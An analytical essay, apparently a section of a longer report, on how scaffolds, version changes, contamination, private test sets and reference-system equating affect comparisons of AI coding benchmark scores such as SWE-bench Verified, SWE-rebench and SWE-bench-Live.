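The CAIS results show how much a shared scaffold can change a comparison. The GPT models ran at their second-highest effort level or above, labelled "xhigh":

| Model | CAIS, Terminus-2 | CAIS, Codex | Developer's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | none reported | 53.4% |
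| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | none reported | 51.6% |

Claude Opus 4.6 is 6.2 points ahead of GPT-5.4 in Terminus-2 but 4.3 points behind it in the developers' own figures. The shared scaffold also makes the small GPT models look much weaker: GPT-5.4 mini trails the full model by 12 points in Terminus-2 and by 4 in Codex. The first column is therefore a poor guide for a developer who plans to use Codex. But the last column doesn't show which model is better either, because each company chose its own test conditions.

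Models do not always score higher in their vendors' scaffolds than in a shared one. On the February 2026 leaderboard of SWE-rebench (2026), Opus 4.6 solved 65.3% of tasks in the shared scaffold and 58.4% in Claude Code, where each task also cost over four times as much. Products such as Claude Code are designed for interactive use, so in an automated run they may stop to ask a question and never produce a patch.

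Vals AI lists GPT-5.5 at 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in Codex. The Codex runs may have used less reasoning effort, since they took under two minutes per task, compared with seven in mini-SWE-agent. A model's score in its vendor's own product therefore isn't necessarily the best it can achieve, and evaluators who want to measure that limit have to configure the product carefully.

Using the same scaffold for every model can also hold some models back. In September 2025, the SWE-rebench team tested GPT-5 with its reasoning carried over between steps, but kept the result off the leaderboard because the team's scaffold didn't yet do this for other models. Two months later, the team switched all OpenAI models to the interface that keeps reasoning. The first decision is defensible because it treats all models alike, and the second because it runs each model as its developer intended.

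Studies can avoid choosing between the two conditions by reporting both. Williams and colleagues did this for their two best models, and Epoch AI added Claude Code and Codex to its Verified runs in February 2026. SWE-rebench lists such products in a different colour, as reference points. The distinction is useful because a product may use more than one model. When the SWE-rebench team ran Claude Code with Opus 4.5 in late 2025, the smaller Haiku 4.5 produced about 30% of the steps.

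### What Epoch AI's new scaffold did to old scores

Fixed test conditions can change between versions of an evaluation. On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI replaced the scaffold, the environments and the token limits of its SWE-bench Verified runs all at once. Its benchmark page reports that scores rose significantly but gives no figure. Epoch AI reran key models, and its default graph now shows only results from version 2.0.0 onwards.

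Readers could no longer compare a model's January score with a new model's March score, though both came from the same evaluator under the same benchmark name. For models that Epoch AI reran, readers can use the new results. Models it didn't rerun drop out of the default graph, and their old scores understate what they would get now by an unknown amount. Epoch AI improved the tools, repaired the environments and increased the budgets at the same time, so the new scores also don't show which change raised results the most.

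Epoch AI was right to upgrade its set-up, since a scaffold that holds models back understates what they can do. It also kept a public changelog and gave the upgrade a new major version number. For smaller changes in the following weeks, such as corrected token counting for Google's models, it raised only the last digit of the version number, because it didn't expect them to affect existing scores.

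### BEHELM and the framework people already use

Some researchers want to share far more than a scaffold. Rodriguez-Cardenas, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Benchmarking Infrastructure for LLMs In Software Engineering*, propose BEHELM, a common platform for testing models on many software tasks. They drew on a survey of benchmarks and a workshop, and name three gaps:

- Datasets consist mostly of code and text, and leave out much of what developers work with, such as build files, review comments and the history of changes.
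- Researchers rely on measures from machine learning, such as F1 and BLEU, which don't show whether code is secure or easy to maintain.
- Each group collects and cleans its data in its own way, often without documenting it. Dataset construction often takes 50% to 75% of the effort behind a paper.

BEHELM would classify each test by task, programming language, input size, output size, and the types of input and output (code to text, for example). It would then measure accuracy, efficiency, interpretability, bias, fairness and robustness for each combination. A researcher could choose bug fixing in Java, with a prompt as input and a whole method as output, and see how a model does on all six measures.

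Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues name five tasks, five languages, four input sizes, four output sizes and four types, which combine into 1,600 scenarios. Six measures for each scenario give 9,600 results per model. Many of the scenarios make no sense, such as detecting duplicated code and returning a whole file, but testing even a tenth of them would take a great deal of data.

A more serious weakness is that none of the five properties covers the scaffold, the model's settings, the time limit or network access, so two teams could pick the same BEHELM scenario and still get scores ten points apart. Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues list testing modern coding tools among their open questions. For now, BEHELM is a design and a plan, and the paper presenting it contains no results from it.

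Evaluators have started to share Harbor, a tool from the creators of Terminal-Bench that packages tasks and runs agents on them in containers. CAIS and Williams and colleagues use it, and Google's Android team moved its coding benchmark to it in July 2026, according to the changelog of Android Developers (2026). With Harbor, one team can run another's tasks with little extra work, but researchers still have to decide which measure or scaffold is right.

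A shared framework can spread faults as well as good practice. CAIS found that agents running SWE-Bench Pro in Harbor could access the developers' fixes. CAIS contributed repairs, but warned that the official copies of the tasks might remain unpatched. Two teams that report "SWE-Bench Pro, run in Harbor" may therefore have given their agents different access to those fixes.

### Benchmarks with new tasks every month

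A fixed set of public tasks gradually enters the training data of new models, so SWE-rebench replaces its tasks. The team at Nebius, a cloud computing company, gathers recent GitHub issues with an automated pipeline and runs about thirty models on them in the same scaffold, with five attempts per task. The team flags a result as possibly contaminated if any task is older than the model's release.

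Andriushchenko (2026) publishes its tasks, so outsiders can check the work. By June 2026, 860 were available with ready-made containers.

SWE-rebench's monthly test sets are small. The February 2026 set has 57 tasks. Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3% and a standard error of 0.66 points, but that error covers only the differences between five runs on the same tasks. Opus solved 34 of the 57 in every run and 17 in none, so most of the uncertainty comes from which issues happened to be available that month. If the tasks are a random sample of such issues, the 95% margin is about 12 points either way. The team later switched to larger batches. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* (2026) describes one with 110 tasks from March to May, which would reduce the margin to about 8 points.

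Old models are also missing from the comparison. In the February window, 63 of the table's 97 rows have no score because the team hadn't run those models on the new tasks.

Choosing recent tasks doesn't guarantee that a model hasn't seen their code. Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues point out that programmers copy code between projects, so the model may have seen the code behind a new task in another project.

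*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces a similar benchmark, SWE-bench-Live, with 1,319 tasks from 93 projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the OpenHands scaffold solved 19.25% of them, compared with 43.20% of those in SWE-bench Verified under the same settings. The researchers suspect that agents are too closely fitted to the older benchmark.

Differences in task difficulty could explain much of that gap. People had removed unfair tasks from Verified, but nobody screened the Live tasks by hand. The Live tasks also have longer fixes, averaging 103 lines compared with about 33 in the original SWE-bench, and the system solved fewer than one in ten tasks whose fix was longer than 100 lines.

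Zhang, He and colleagues also compared tasks within Live. The system solved 23.0% of the 216 tasks from projects that appear in SWE-bench and 18.9% of the tasks from other projects, even though those projects are smaller and should be easier. This fits their suspicion, but a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six.

Scores on SWE-bench-Live are comparable only if models are tested on the same tasks, but the benchmark needs new tasks to limit contamination from training data. Its maintainers add 50 tasks a month to one part of the dataset and keep two other parts frozen for the leaderboard. The frozen tasks can still become contaminated as newer models are trained. When the maintainers added results for Claude 4.5, they noted that the model might have seen the answers, since its knowledge extends to July 2025.

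### Private test sets

Evaluators can also keep tasks secret. CodeSOTA, a site that collects benchmark results, lists 1,865 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, of which 731 are public and the rest are split into a commercial set and a held-out set. If one model does much worse on the private tasks than on the public ones while other models don't, contamination is a likely reason.

Keeping solutions secret works only if the underlying code is private too. Williams and colleagues blocked their agents from looking up solutions, but acknowledge that the models may have been trained on the public project behind the tasks. They suggest adding a private set of tasks as a further safeguard. Each published task also contains a canary, a fixed string of text that people can later search for in training data.

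Running a benchmark can leak its tasks, because evaluators testing a closed model have to send them to the company that made it or to a company that hosts it. For open models, Epoch AI notes that evaluators may avoid the developer's own service because other hosts often promise better data security. But faults in those hosts' services can lower scores.

The biggest drawback of a private benchmark is that outsiders can't find its mistakes. OpenAI's audits of Verified and Pro and the repairs by Dan and colleagues all required access to the tasks. A private benchmark may have just as many broken tests, and readers have to trust its owner to look for them. Independent auditors who sign a confidentiality agreement could check the tasks without publishing them, although readers would still have to trust the auditors.

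### One standard or many

The main argument for a single standard is that it saves work. When every team tests on the same tasks under the same rules, each new score can be compared with all the earlier ones, and nobody has to rebuild or rerun another team's method. Vals AI's Verified table has 88 entries, 84 of them in the same scaffold, which allows thousands of pairwise comparisons from one run per entry.

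But developers optimize for a benchmark once it becomes standard. The *SWE-rebench* paper warns that they often tune scaffolds on parts of SWE-bench. Standard benchmarks also become less useful over time. Within two years of introducing Verified, OpenAI had given up on both Verified and Pro. Vals AI's last update shows seven models between 95% and 97%, a spread of ten tasks. Even identical test conditions can't separate models that solve nearly every task.

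Using many benchmarks reduces the benefit of tuning a model to any one of them and the harm done if one fails, but it makes scores harder to compare. Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues note that top models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified but 23% on SWE-bench Pro, and take this as a strong sign of memorisation. However, Pro's tasks are longer and harder, so a model that had memorised neither set would also score lower on Pro. Without a way to link scores on the two benchmarks, nobody can tell how much of the drop comes from memorisation.

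A workable compromise is to standardise the procedure but keep changing the tasks, as SWE-rebench does. Researchers then still need a way to compare results on each new set of tasks with results on the previous one.

### Linking two versions through shared systems

Exam boards also have to compare scores across versions of a test, because they write new questions every year. They use statistical methods called equating to put the scores on one scale, and researchers still refine these methods for difficult cases, as in *Sequential generalized kernel equating* (2026). For a benchmark, the simplest method is to run a few reference systems on both versions and see how their scores change.

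SWE-rebench changed both its tasks and its rules between its January and February 2026 sets. The team removed worked examples from the prompt, dropped an 80-step limit, and described the functions that some hidden tests call by name. The January scores below come from AI-Radar (2026) and, for the two Kimi models, from the leaderboard's own notes.

Take Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 as the reference systems. Opus rose from 51.7% to 65.3% and MiniMax from 39.6% to 54.6%. The straight line through these two points has a slope of (65.3 − 54.6)/(51.7 − 39.6) ≈ 0.884, so the predicted February score is

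54.6 + 0.884 × (January score − 39.6)

| System | January | February, predicted | February, actual | Actual minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 51.0% | 64.7% | 64.4% | −0.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.8% | 58.3% | 57.4% | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 40.0% | 55.0% | 54.4% | −0.6 |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 56.8% | 62.8% | +6.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 53.1% | 58.5% | +5.4 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 52.9% | 66.4% | 58.4% | −8.0 |

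The link works well for the first three systems. With it, a reader who had only GPT-5.2's January score could have placed the model correctly on the February table, whereas the raw score of 51.0% would have put it near the bottom third.

For the other three, the link's error is larger than many of the gaps readers care about. Claude Code probably missed part of the rise because it doesn't use the shared scaffold, so removing the step limit didn't affect it. A link holds only for systems that the change affects the same way it affects the reference systems.

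GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 gained more than the reference systems, for reasons that can't be determined from the scores. Kimi K2.5 was 5.9 points behind Kimi K2 Thinking in January and 1.1 points ahead in February. A single conversion from old scores to new ones that preserves rank order can't reproduce this reversal. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) has the same limitation across many benchmarks, which it links by fitting one rising curve for each. It includes an optional correction for models that do unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks.

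The prediction also depends on the choice of reference systems. If GLM-5 replaced MiniMax as the weaker reference system, the line would predict 62.1% for MiniMax, 7.5 points too high. Using more reference systems, spread across the range of scores, reduces the risk of such errors, and their scatter around the line roughly indicates the size of the error. Reference systems that solve nearly everything or nearly nothing help little, because their scores barely move when the difficulty changes.

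Even a good link doesn't explain why scores rose. When the team ran 13 models on two sets of tasks from early 2025 in an unchanged scaffold, no model's score differed by more than 4.4 points between the sets. Scores rose by 13 to 21 points in 2026, which suggests that the new rules caused much of the increase, though the 2025 models scored lower and had less room to fall. Running the two reference systems on the January tasks under the February rules would test this directly.

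Such runs are cheap for a benchmark of this size. At the leaderboard's February prices, five attempts at each of 57 tasks cost about $320 for Opus 4.6 and $37 for MiniMax M2.5. If Epoch AI's graph had shown the old and new scores of each rerun model side by side, as Cognition did for eight models when it revised FrontierCode, readers could have estimated how the other models would now score.

Evaluators have to run the reference systems on the next version of a benchmark before those systems are retired. Google's Android team archived seven models from its benchmark in June 2026, including one it had added two months earlier. Archived scores remain readable, but nobody can run a retired model on a new version, so at least one reference system should have open weights.
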